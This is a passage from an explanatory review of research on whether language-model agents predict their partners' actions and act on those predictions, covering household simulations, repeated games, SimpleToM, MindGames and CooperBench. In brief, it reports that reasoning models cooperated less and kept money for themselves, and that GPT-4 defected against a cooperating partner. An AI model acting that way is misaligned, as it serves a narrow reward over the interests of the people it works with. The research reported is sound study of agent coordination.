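The table shows how often the agents named the right type of action. The first number in each cell is for the robot predicting the human, and the second is for the human predicting the robot. "Both" means the agents could see each other and exchange object knowledge when they were in the same room.

| Model | Lenient, neither | Lenient, both | Strict, neither | Strict, both |
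|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8% / 29.5% | 37.9% / 34.2% | 23.1% / 20.7% | 26.2% / 23.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5% / 41.8% | 55.5% / 55.8% | 27.5% / 26.9% | 35.4% / 32.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.0% / 36.4% | 52.4% / 52.7% | 23.1% / 21.0% | 30.3% / 27.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.9% / 31.2% | 49.0% / 54.7% | 18.7% / 18.5% | 31.5% / 31.5% |

The best score is about 56% on the lenient target and about 35% on the strict one. Across all models and settings, switching to the strict target removes 36.5% of the correct answers on average, so roughly a third of what looks like prediction under the lenient target is recognition of what the partner was already doing.

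In the control with complete object knowledge, the agents already knew where everything was, so seeing the partner added only information about its current action. When the larger Llama model could see its partner, its lenient score rose by 8.6 points for the robot and 6.6 for the human, but its strict score fell by 0.3 and 2.8 points. The added information didn't help it predict what the partner would do next.

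The chance of predicting a whole action correctly is the chance of getting its type right multiplied by the chance of getting all the details right when the type is right. Under strict scoring, the larger Llama model's robot with both kinds of information got the type right 35.4% of the time and all the details right in 65.5% of those cases. It therefore predicted the complete action 23.2% of the time, the best result in any of the ordinary runs.

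Seeing the partner and exchanging knowledge about objects mostly helped agents predict the type of action the partner would take next. Under lenient scoring, having both raised type accuracy by nearly 15 points on average. Among predictions with the right type, the share that also named the right main object rose by only 4.2 points for the robot and 1.0 for the human. An agent could often tell that its partner was going to put something down without knowing which object it would be.

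Complete knowledge of the objects helped the larger Llama model with both parts. When it had the type right, it named the right main object about 80% of the time, up from at most 75%. But its strict type accuracy was still only 43.8% for the robot and 45.9% for the human, the highest strict scores in the study. Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is knowing which of several plausible actions the partner will choose.

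That choice wasn't random, because the researchers set the models' sampling temperature to 0, which makes each model always continue with the text to which it assigns the highest probability. Both agents also ran the same model, so a robot that could reconstruct the exact text in front of its partner could in principle run the model on it and predict the partner's action correctly almost every time. Unlike the robot in Ana's flat, this one has the model that makes its partner's decisions, but it lacks the partner's history, which includes private reasoning at every earlier step.

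Some of the scores are lower than an agent would get by always predicting "Done". In the setting without sight or exchange, DeepSeek's robot made 39.0% of its predictions after the human had finished, when "Done" was the right answer. Always answering "Done" would therefore have scored at least 39.0%, but DeepSeek's robot scored 27.9% under lenient scoring and 18.7% under strict scoring. The same rule beats the strict score in 11 of the 32 combinations of model, setting and agent. Only the larger Llama model always does better than it.

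By the same figures, at least half of the predictions DeepSeek made after the human had finished must have been wrong, because only 18.7% of all its predictions were right. The robot often expected more work from a partner that had stopped. This error is understandable, since the robot couldn't see the human from another room, but a robot that acts on this expectation may wait for help that isn't coming.

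### What the predictions did to the work

Both kinds of information helped the stronger models when they made no explicit predictions. Seeing the partner reduced the share of unnecessary object moves from 44.3% to 33.0% for Gemini and from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek. Exchanging knowledge about objects shortened episodes by about a quarter for both models but barely changed how many tasks they completed.

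Asking for predictions usually made things worse. Each cell shows the share of tasks completed without prediction and then with it.

| Model | Neither | Exchange only | Sight only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 → 55.0% | 54.3 → 56.2% | 58.8 → 56.6% | 62.3 → 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 → 72.9% | 76.9 → 72.1% | 76.2 → 72.5% | 77.5 → 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4 → 76.0% | 79.9 → 75.8% | 81.2 → 79.1% | 81.1 → 78.6% |
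| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3 → 75.2% | 82.2 → 75.6% | 83.6 → 78.4% | 82.4 → 80.0% |

Success fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. It rose only for the smaller Llama model with exchange only, by 1.9 points, which is small enough to be chance. That model had done unusually badly in this setting to begin with. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that it couldn't make sense of objects that appeared in its record without explanation, and that having to predict the partner led it to connect them with the partner's work.

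The agents mentioned their partner in 55–100% of planning steps when asked for predictions, compared with 10–53% when not asked. Without prediction, the models that mentioned their partner more often also completed more tasks, but this relationship disappeared once the prompt required them to discuss the partner. DeepSeek then mentioned its partner in nearly every step, including in the setting where its robot had the lowest accuracy of all.

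Szlatincsán and colleagues attribute the lower success to premature commitment, in which an agent acts on what it expects its partner to do before seeing the partner do it. If the robot predicts that the human will move the plant, it may treat that as done and turn to something else. If the human never moves the plant, the task fails even though both agents worked sensibly on everything else.

Some of the results fit this account. Unnecessary object moves fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so the agents mostly did not fail by getting in each other's way. They seem to have left more work to each other. The drop in DeepSeek's success when it was asked for predictions also shrank steadily as those predictions improved. The drop was 7.1 points when its robot's lenient type accuracy was 27.9%, and 2.4 points when accuracy reached 49.0%.

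The larger Llama model doesn't show this pattern. Its lenient accuracy rose from 38.5% to 55.5% for the robot, but the performance loss from prediction grew from 3.1 to 4.7 points. With complete object knowledge, the loss fell to 1.6 points when the agent couldn't see its partner and 0.6 when it could. The study didn't properly test premature commitment, which would require deliberately giving the same agents better or worse predictions and counting the subtasks left undone.

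### Other reasons why success might have fallen

The prompt that asks for a prediction is longer than the ordinary one and lists everything the partner can do. The reply also has to fit more into the same 250-token limit, since the model now reasons about two agents and names two actions. This extra load could explain some of the drop in success. A control prompt of similar length that didn't ask for a prediction would help separate the effect of the load from the effect of predicting.

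The prompt's worked example may also make a model more likely to predict that its partner will do the same kind of thing as it does. In the example, the model predicts that its partner will explore a room and decides to explore one itself.

Each setting also had only one run. The standard error of a single success rate is 1.2–1.6 points, so a drop of 2 points in one comparison is weak evidence. The consistency across comparisons is stronger evidence. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a result as lopsided as 15 out of 16 would occur about once in 2,000 tries. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they share four models and the same 1,000 tasks. But the average drop is 2.8 points for the smaller Llama model, 4.1 for the larger one, 3.3 for Gemini and 5.3 for DeepSeek, so no single model is responsible for the result. The drop is probably real for these models with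 this prompt.

How far this finding extends beyond the four models tested is much less certain. None of them was a frontier model when the study appeared in October 2026. The study also used a language model to simulate the human, rather than a person with their own habits. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) instead has models predict the next moves of real collaborators. Predictions can also help other kinds of agent. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Overcooked agents that based their actions on a prediction of their human partner's behaviour scored higher than versions that didn't.

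### Predicting a partner by asking what you would do

Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that Gemini predicts its partner's next action from what it would do itself, which they call self-projection. Exchanging object knowledge improved Gemini's strict type accuracy by 7.3 points for the robot and 8.4 for the human, while seeing the partner improved it by only 4.5 and 4.9. If two copies of a model have the same information about the objects, what one would do is a good guide to what the other will do. The researchers inferred self-projection from the scores and didn't test for it directly.

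A simpler experiment shows where self-projection fails. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, choose among eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. Both agents saw all the balls, chose at the same time and couldn't communicate. Their prompts differed only in calling one agent the leader and the other the follower. In some tasks the balls were light, and an agent got one only if the other chose a different ball. In others the balls were heavy, and both agents had to choose the same ball to lift it.

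Yuan and colleagues tried three methods that make each agent predict the other's choice, and compared each prediction with the ball the other agent then chose. After the first step, 74–92% of predictions were right with heavy balls, but only about 30% were right with light balls under all three methods, even though the agents could see each other's earlier choices.

Suppose two agents are choosing between a red ball and a blue one, and each reaches for the blue ball because it expects the other to take the red. Both predictions are wrong, and the agents collide. Each has correctly guessed where its partner's reasoning starts, but has overlooked that the partner is making a prediction too. Thinking one step further doesn't help if both agents do it.

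Random choice can't reliably solve this either. If both agents choose from *K* balls with the same probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₖ, they pick the same ball with probability *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ². This sum is smallest when every ball is equally likely, and then it equals 1/*K*. With eight balls, the agents therefore collide at least one time in eight. To clear the table in four steps, they have to avoid a collision with eight, six, four and two balls left, which they manage with probability of at most

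7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%.

They can do better only if something makes their probabilities differ, such as calling one the leader and the other the follower. Choosing the same ball is much easier, because two agents with the same probabilities always agree if both put all the probability on one ball.

The high accuracy with heavy balls is therefore weak evidence that agents understand their partners. Agents that made no predictions completed 96.7% of those tasks, more than agents using any of the three prediction methods. Agents could often agree by choosing whatever stood out to both of them, such as the first ball on the list.

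Yuan and colleagues showed one agent the list of targets in reverse order and told both agents that their orders might differ. With the simplest prediction method, success on heavy targets fell from 86.7% to 1.3%. Neither agent could know its partner's exact order, but both could have settled on alphabetical order without communicating. With light targets, the same change raised success from 72.7% to 85.3%, because the agents tended to start from opposite ends of the list.

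Replacing one of the two Qwen agents with Google's Gemma-4-26B also helped. Average success with the simplest prediction method rose from 71.1% to 83.8%, higher than the 78.0% that two Gemma agents achieved. Two different models are less likely to make the same choice for the same reason. Pairing Qwen with a smaller, weaker Qwen model didn't help.

Wrong predictions did less damage in the ball task than in the household task. With light balls, the simplest prediction method raised success from 40.7% to 72.7%, although most of its predictions were wrong. A wrong prediction can still help by sending an agent to a ball that its partner doesn't want. If both agents leave the same ball alone, it stays in view for the next step. In the household task, a plant that each agent leaves to the other may stay in the hallway until the end.

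### Better methods and newer models

The agents in the household may still be predictable despite the low scores. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, also predicted what language-model agents do in PARTNR, but with a method called ROTE. A language model watches an agent and writes many short Python programs that might explain its behaviour, such as "find toys and put them on chairs". ROTE then weights each program by how well it fits what the agent has done so far, and predicts the next action by a vote among the best programs.

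The weights follow from Bayes' rule. Each program assigns probability 1 − ε to the action it predicts and divides the small remainder ε equally among the other actions. A program's new weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to each observed action. PARTNR has 19 possible actions in this test. If ε is 0.1 (a value chosen here for illustration), a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.1/18, or about 0.006. If two programs have equal weights and only one predicts the next action correctly, that program then has 162 times the weight of the other.

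ROTE predicted the agents' next actions more accurately than asking a language model directly, which is essentially what Szlatincsán and colleagues did. It also outperformed a model fine-tuned on the agents' past behaviour and a method that infers their beliefs and goals. So an agent's past actions contain useful information that a language model doesn't fully use when asked directly for a prediction.

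However, the test was easier than the household one in important ways. ROTE was an outside observer with a record of what the agent had observed and done, whereas a robot in the household test loses sight of its partner whenever they are in different rooms. Jha and colleagues also scored only the type of action, not its object or place, and made one prediction per episode, near the end. The language models they used for prediction were all small, with at most 16 billion parameters.

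Newer models are probably better at inferring facts about their partners. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested five models, from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 5.5, on inferring hidden facts about teammates, such as which convention a player follows in the card game Hanabi. Knowing such facts would help a model predict a teammate's next action, though inferring them is a different task. When the models had some evidence about a teammate, the error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5.

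Copies of the same model tended to make the same mistakes. The chance that three copies all wrongly predicted a teammate's next action fell only from 16% to 9%. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. When one copy of Claude Opus 5.5 made a wrong prediction, the other two were also wrong about four times out of five, so comparing their predictions would have caught few of the errors.

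## From a correct prediction to a fitting action

A correct prediction helps an agent only if it changes what the agent does. A language model can produce the prediction and the action through separate reasoning.

This happens partly because a model carries nothing over from one prompt to the next except the text its harness passes on. If one prompt asks what the partner will do and another asks for the model's own move, the second answer can't draw on the first unless the harness copies the first answer into the second prompt. The model could make the forecast again while choosing its move, but nothing requires it to. Van Duijn and colleagues treat this as one case of a wider "knowing-doing gap" between what models can state and how they act.

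### Literal loss and functional regret

Riemer and colleagues gave each side of the gap its own measure. Suppose a partner makes the moves *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ over *n* rounds, and the agent predicts *â*₁, …, *â*ₙ. The literal loss is

*D*(φ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), φ(*â*₁, …, *â*ₙ)).

Here φ extracts what matters about the moves, and *D* measures how far apart the two results are. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged and *D* is the percentage of wrong predictions. Szlatincsán and colleagues scored only the type of a household action, which amounts to choosing a φ that discards the object and the place. φ can also map behaviour to the belief or goal behind it, so the definition covers questions about Sally too.

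Functional regret compares rewards. If *r*ₜ is what the agent earned in round *t*, and *b*ₜ is what it would have earned by playing the best response to this partner from the start, the regret is

(*b*₁ − *r*₁) + (*b*₂ − *r*₂) + … + (*b*ₙ − *r*ₙ).

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner who always plays Rock, choosing among the three moves with equal probability earns an average of 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (−1) = 0 points per round, while always playing Paper earns 1. The difference, called regret, is 1 point per round, or 100 points over a 100-round match, even if the agent predicts every Rock correctly.

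An evaluator can use the same idea to test whether a task requires adapting to the partner. The evaluator draws two partners at random, finds the best response to the first, and plays it against the second. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, if each partner sticks to a single move, the regret is 0, 1 or 2 points per round with equal probability, or 1.0 on average. In a game where one action is best against every partner, the regret is zero, so an agent's low regret in such a game is not evidence of anticipation.

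### A hundred rounds against one move

Riemer and colleagues compared the models with a small program that keeps a table of what its partner did and what each reply earned. The partner played the same randomly chosen move for all 100 rounds.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
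| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |

The middle column of figures can be calculated almost directly from the first. The best response to a wrong prediction either ties with the partner's real move or loses to it, which gives a regret of 1 or 2 points, or 1.5 on average. Llama 2 70B got 3.2% of its predictions wrong, so best responses to its predictions would give an average regret of 0.048 (3.2% of 1.5). Its actual regret was 20 times as high and barely better than that of random play.

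These models are now several generations old, and their high prediction scores were never very impressive. After an opponent has played Rock for 50 rounds, a model can predict another Rock by continuing a repetitive text, which is what language models learn to do first. At all three sizes of Llama 2, the version without chat training predicted better but played worse than the chat version.

In this experiment, the model also made its prediction after choosing its move, so the prediction had no chance to influence the move. The table shows that the two abilities can come apart, but it doesn't show a model ignoring a forecast that was in front of it. Riemer and colleagues tested that separately by putting Mixtral's prediction into the prompt before it moved. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time, and following them would have meant a regret of only 0.119 per round. Mixtral's actual regret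 was 0.643. That was an improvement on the 0.881 it had when the researchers simply asked it for a move, but most of the gap remained. (The 0.542 in the table comes from a different format, in which they took the move directly from the model's next-word probabilities.)

### Telling the model what its partner will do

In a further test, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B its partner's actual next move and added two games. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities, so they earn points only if they choose the same one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The partner again repeated a single move. The figures are regret per round.

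| Prompt for Llama 3 70B | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.213 | 2.475 | 0.892 |
| Own prediction first | 0.256 | 1.613 | 0.550 |
| Partner's actual move | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| Actual move, with a reminder to maximise reward | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| The same, without the history of play | 1.275 | 2.060 | 0.206 |
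| *Table-based program, for comparison* | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |

A model that knows its partner's move and the payoffs only has to look up which reply earns the most. Llama 3 had both and still did worse than a program that started with neither. Without the history, its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was 1.275, which is worse than random play. Llama 3 had nothing left to work out about its partner, so these errors can't be failures to understand another mind.

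The Prisoner's Dilemma results support the same conclusion. Defecting is the best response whether the partner always cooperates or always defects, so a player doesn't need to predict what the partner will do. Any regret comes from cooperating, which may reflect a preference for cooperation or a failure to compare the payoffs, but can't reflect a failure to connect a prediction with an action.

Riemer and colleagues blame much of the trouble on how hard it is to reason over a long record of play. Removing the record helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma but hurt badly in the other two games, so length can't be the whole explanation.

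### A partner who takes turns

GPT-4 showed a similar gap in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), where it played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes with a simple program. If both players chose football, GPT-4 earned 10 points and the program 7. If both chose ballet, the figures were reversed, and if they chose differently, neither earned anything. The program was designed to alternate between football and ballet because people often settle into taking turns in this game.

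GPT-4 chose football every time, so it met its partner in half the rounds and earned 50 points. Alternating in step with its partner would have earned 85. This partner would never give in, though holding out for football might make sense against one who could. New labels for the options, different currencies and a cover story about a cooking competition made no difference.

Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next choice. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, and from round 3 when the prompt presented it as an observer of two other players. But it didn't act on these predictions when choosing its own moves. When GPT-4 had to predict the partner's choice and reason about it before choosing, it began to alternate from round 5. It then matched its partner's choice in 80% of rounds, which works out at 71 points.

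The improvement also appeared in an experiment with 195 human participants. Those who played against the version that predicted first coordinated with it more often in the Battle of the Sexes and scored higher than those who played against ordinary GPT-4. They were also more likely to think it was human. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, participants' scores hardly changed.

Predicting before acting doesn't always help. In Rock, Paper, Scissors it removed only part of Mixtral's regret, and in the simulated household it usually reduced the number of completed tasks. GPT-4 faced an easy pattern in which the forecast alone determined the right choice, whereas the household agents mostly predicted wrongly, and even when they predicted correctly they had several sensible options.

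Later models differ widely in this game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), where language models played the Battle of the Sexes with each other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the last rounds. GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Because their partners could also adapt, the results don't show how the models would play with a partner that simply takes turns.

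### When the best response is a poor guide

In another of Akata and colleagues' games, a Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 did use what it knew about its partner to choose the best response. Two cooperators earn 8 points each, two defectors earn 5 each, and a lone defector earns 10 while the other player gets nothing. One partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. When the prompt described this plan in advance, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds and earned 95 points, the most possible against this partner.

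This is perfect functional theory of mind by Riemer and colleagues' measure. But the pair earned a total of only 10 points in each of the last nine rounds, when mutual cooperation would have earned them 16. Regret counts only the rewards written into the game. For an agent that is supposed to help its partner, low regret means that its actions are fitting only if those rewards include the partner's interests.

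Predicting only the partner's next move can also lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's previous move. An agent that correctly predicts cooperation in the first round can earn 10 points by defecting, but the partner will then defect in the next round. Over ten rounds, defecting throughout earns 10 + 9 × 5 = 55 points, while cooperating throughout earns 80. To choose well, the agent has to predict how the partner will respond to each of its possible moves.

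### From what people know to what they will do

A model can fail at an earlier step, when it works out what someone knows but doesn't correctly predict what that person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Three human annotators approved every story. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers have since added newer models.

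| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% mean that a model consistently chose the wrong answer. The most likely explanation is that it answered as if Mary knew what the model had read in the story. GPT-4o does this in a published answer about another story, in which a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox and has no reason to suspect that she has hidden a venomous snake in it. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasons about what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake is there, and concludes that the neighbour will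 call animal control.

Some of the errors on the last question may instead come from the word "reasonable", which can describe a decision or its outcome, and buying mouldy chips is a bad outcome. Safety training may also make models reluctant to approve of anything harmful. Both explanations work less well for the question about what Mary will do.

Reminding a model of its own answer about what the person knew helped a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging whether behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o's score rose from 49.5% to 82.8% on prediction and from 15.3% to 42.2% on judgment. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had almost no effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less than the reminder in most cases. The models could often use the relevant fact once it was in the prompt,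 but didn't produce it unprompted.

All of this is still literal theory of mind in Riemer and colleagues' terms, because the model answers questions but never acts. A robot could answer every such question about Ana correctly and still, like Llama 2, do nothing useful with the answers.

### Asking before acting

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, made players gather the facts about their partner themselves. In their game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular proposal out of three. The target is a scripted program that picks whichever proposal best fits its values and the information it has. The persuader can't lie, but can choose which facts to reveal. Usually the target lacks four facts, and revealing the right two wins the game. Revealing all four loses it, because a different proposal then fits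 the target's values better.

In one condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and wants, so a single well-chosen message is enough. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of these games, and people won 22%. In the other condition, the persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants by asking. People won 29% of these games, and o1-preview won 18%, which was not significantly above the 10% that Moore and colleagues set as a generous estimate of chance.

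The models went wrong by not asking enough about the target. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while the models did so in at most 23%. o1-preview also revealed 2.3 facts on average in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, so it had often given away too much before it could have learned what the target wanted.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of other minds that language models lack. Their follow-up tests make this less certain. When the format forced o1-preview to choose on each turn between revealing a fact and asking a question, it won 80% of games. Showing it one successful game raised its score to 60%. Each variant used only 20 games, but the differences are large. The model could ask useful questions and use the answers, but it mostly failed to recognize that it should ask. Moore and colleagues also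 suspect that many participants hadn't fully understood the instructions, which would make the human scores too low.

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (ICML 2026) tests language models on a board game in which players give hints that their teammates should understand and their opponents should not. A good hint depends on what each listener already knows. The models did worse on key measures of play than both people and simple programs that compare words by how similarly they are used. The benchmark also includes versions of two classic psychology experiments, on which leading reasoning models did significantly worse than older models.

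### Social reasoning or ordinary decision-making

The experiments with Llama 3 suggest that much of the gap has little to do with other minds. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found further evidence for this by examining models' internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played games in which each player had two actions and the opponent chose between its actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate those probabilities from the language model's internal activity just before it moved.

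Playing the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The size of the loss is more informative than this percentage, which includes games where the gain was tiny because the model put only a small probability on the worse action. Llama's own choices covered 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play, and following the probe would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. Acting on the probabilities the models stated when asked would also have beaten their actual play.

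The decoded estimate is close to a tally of the opponent's past moves, which were all in the prompt. The models had trouble turning that tally into a choice. They also favoured actions labelled with particular letters, regardless of the payoffs. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the estimate into the prompt, the models' actions changed a lot, but their earnings didn't reliably rise.

In some of these games, a player can choose the better action without the tally. If a player's four payoffs are drawn independently from the same range, one action is better whatever the opponent does in half of all games. A model that plays the worse action in such a game has made an ordinary mistake about payoffs. However, the prompt required the model to answer with only a single letter, which makes the arithmetic harder. A model that can write out its reasoning may lose much less.

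For a newer model, working out what the opponent thinks seems to be harder than choosing an action once that is known. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) use a version of hide-and-seek in which each player chooses one of two actions and the seeker wins if the choices match. The opponents are programs that form beliefs about the other player, so their beliefs and action probabilities are known exactly. On 54 decisions taken from recorded matches, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it had to estimate its opponent's belief and 96.3% of the time when the researchers supplied the true belief.

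Once GPT-5.4 has correct information about what a seeker expects, it needs only a short deduction to choose its action. If the seeker expects it to choose the first action, the seeker will choose the first action, so GPT-5.4 should choose the second. Llama 3 often failed at an even shorter step. In a separate set of 24 matches, however, GPT-5.4's own estimates of its opponents' beliefs were less accurate than always answering 50%. The intervention covers only six matches, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but an improvement from 36 correct choices to 52 is too large to dismiss.

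Training can also make an agent act consistently on bad forecasts. Xie and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for accurate probabilities, and the parts of its answers then agreed with each other more than 99% of the time. But its forecasts on new matches were still worse than a constant guess. Its choices followed from those forecasts, unlike the choices of Llama 2, which made good forecasts but did not act on them.

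Different models therefore fail at different points. The older ones often couldn't choose a good reply even when they knew the partner's move. O1-preview and GPT-5.4 used information about a partner well when it was given to them, but did much worse when they had to obtain or infer it. In *SimpleToM*, models had the information but didn't use it in their reasoning until they were reminded of it. Only the first of these failures is purely a problem of ordinary decision-making. The others involve reasoning about other people, which includes asking what a partner wants and noticing that Mary's ignorance matters.

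### What reasoning models change

Training models to reason at length has reduced regret against simple partners. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Against partners who repeated one move in Rock, Paper, Scissors, its regret was 0.074 per round, slightly lower than the table-based program's 0.083. Yet the model predicted only 63.7% of those moves correctly, and its regret would have been 0.544 if it had acted on its predictions.

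An agent can play well without predicting well, because it can choose its moves from the results of earlier rounds. If Paper keeps winning, the agent can keep playing Paper without predicting its partner's next move. Low regret against a constant partner is therefore weak evidence that the agent has modelled that partner, just as a correct prediction is weak evidence that the agent will act well.

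Partners who react to the agent's own moves are a harder test in some games. Against tit-for-tat-style partners, the same model's regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was 0.906, nearly as high as that of random play against a constant partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it predicted 88.9% of moves correctly but had a regret of 4.789 per round, compared with 0.248 for the table-based program. In the Battle of the Sexes, its regret was only 0.045.

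More reasoning doesn't bring steady gains elsewhere either. In *SimpleToM*, raising o1's reasoning effort lifted its behaviour score only from 58.8% to 60.2%, and GPT-5 scored the same as Claude 3 Opus, which doesn't have this kind of training. Reasoning may also change what a model tries to achieve. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado found that reasoning models cooperated less in economic games, and that groups with more of these models earned less in total. Such a model may predict that its partners will contribute to a common fund and respond by keeping its own money.

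GPT-5.4 played hide-and-seek against a program that models how its opponent learns. Asking GPT-5.4 to write down a prediction and a best reply before acting raised its score by 9.0 points per 50-round match when it was the hider. When it was the seeker, the gain was 1.7 points, which could be chance. A much newer model than GPT-4 can therefore still benefit from having to connect its forecast with its action, but the benefit depends on its role.

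The newest models rarely make obvious mistakes when playing games. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had ten models play newly generated betting games against opponents that follow an equilibrium strategy, which no other strategy can beat on average. The five frontier models broke even. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra chose an action with zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. In games of this kind, it evidently makes almost none of the mistakes about payoffs that hampered Llama 3.

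Low regret against an equilibrium opponent doesn't show whether a model adapts to its actual partner. *GENSTRAT* finds that, in games lasting a single deal, reasoning about the opponent "does not yet pay off", and the equilibrium opponents have no weaknesses to discover. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. Every strategy has zero regret against it, even playing Rock in every round, so a model could score perfectly and still fail to switch to Paper when its partner always plays Rock.

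## Keeping expectations in step when agents work in parallel

Two coding agents on the same project often can't see each other's changes as they work, whereas players of Rock, Paper, Scissors see each other's moves after every round. While one agent writes code that calls a function, the other may be renaming that function in a separate copy of the project. Until someone combines the two copies, each agent can learn what the other has changed only from messages, so it has to keep updating its expectations from what the other tells it.

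### Two features in two copies of the code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks, each starting from a real open-source project such as the image library Pillow. Two agents each receive a description of one new feature and can't see the other's description. Each agent can edit files and run commands in its own copy of the code, for up to 100 actions, but can't open the other's copy. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message appears in the partner's prompt at its next step. An evaluation program then merges the two sets of changes, called patches, and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the tests.

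The features are small, with an average of 52 changed lines in 1.4 files. The researchers wrote the tests by hand. For each group of features, they also wrote one solution that implements every feature and passes every test, so the two features in a task are always compatible. They made the features overlap on purpose, and in 77.3% of the tasks their own separate solutions conflict when merged.

For comparison, a single agent implemented both features.

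| Model | One agent | Two agents | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 tasks (48%) | 183 tasks (28%) | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 73% |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the first two rows as a success rate of about 25%, roughly half that of one agent. The gap was widest on medium-difficulty tasks. Coding skill did not reliably predict how much of its success a model kept. MiniMax-M2 coded much better than either Qwen model but lost the most.

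Any job gets harder when it is split, so the gap alone doesn't show that the agents coordinated badly. The version of the paper published in October 2026 addresses this in two ways. Khatua and colleagues looked at tasks where each agent could implement its own feature when working alone, and the best models still failed about half of them when working together. They also gave tasks to pairs of human developers under the same constraints. The human pairs solved nine out of ten, while agents solved three out of ten, so people can evidently cope with the constraints.

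Success also fell as the number of agents grew. On 46 tasks that were easier than average, it was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brought its own feature, some of this fall would happen without any coordination problem, because more features would have to work. If features succeeded independently, a 68.6% success rate for two would mean 82.8% for each feature, which gives 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual fall was steeper. One possible reason is that three agents form three pairs that can clash, and four agents form six. A fair comparison would also need the success rate of one agent implementing three or four features.

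### Where to edit and what to build

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, split about equally among plans, questions and updates. Khatua and colleagues reran the tasks without the message channel and found no significant difference in success.

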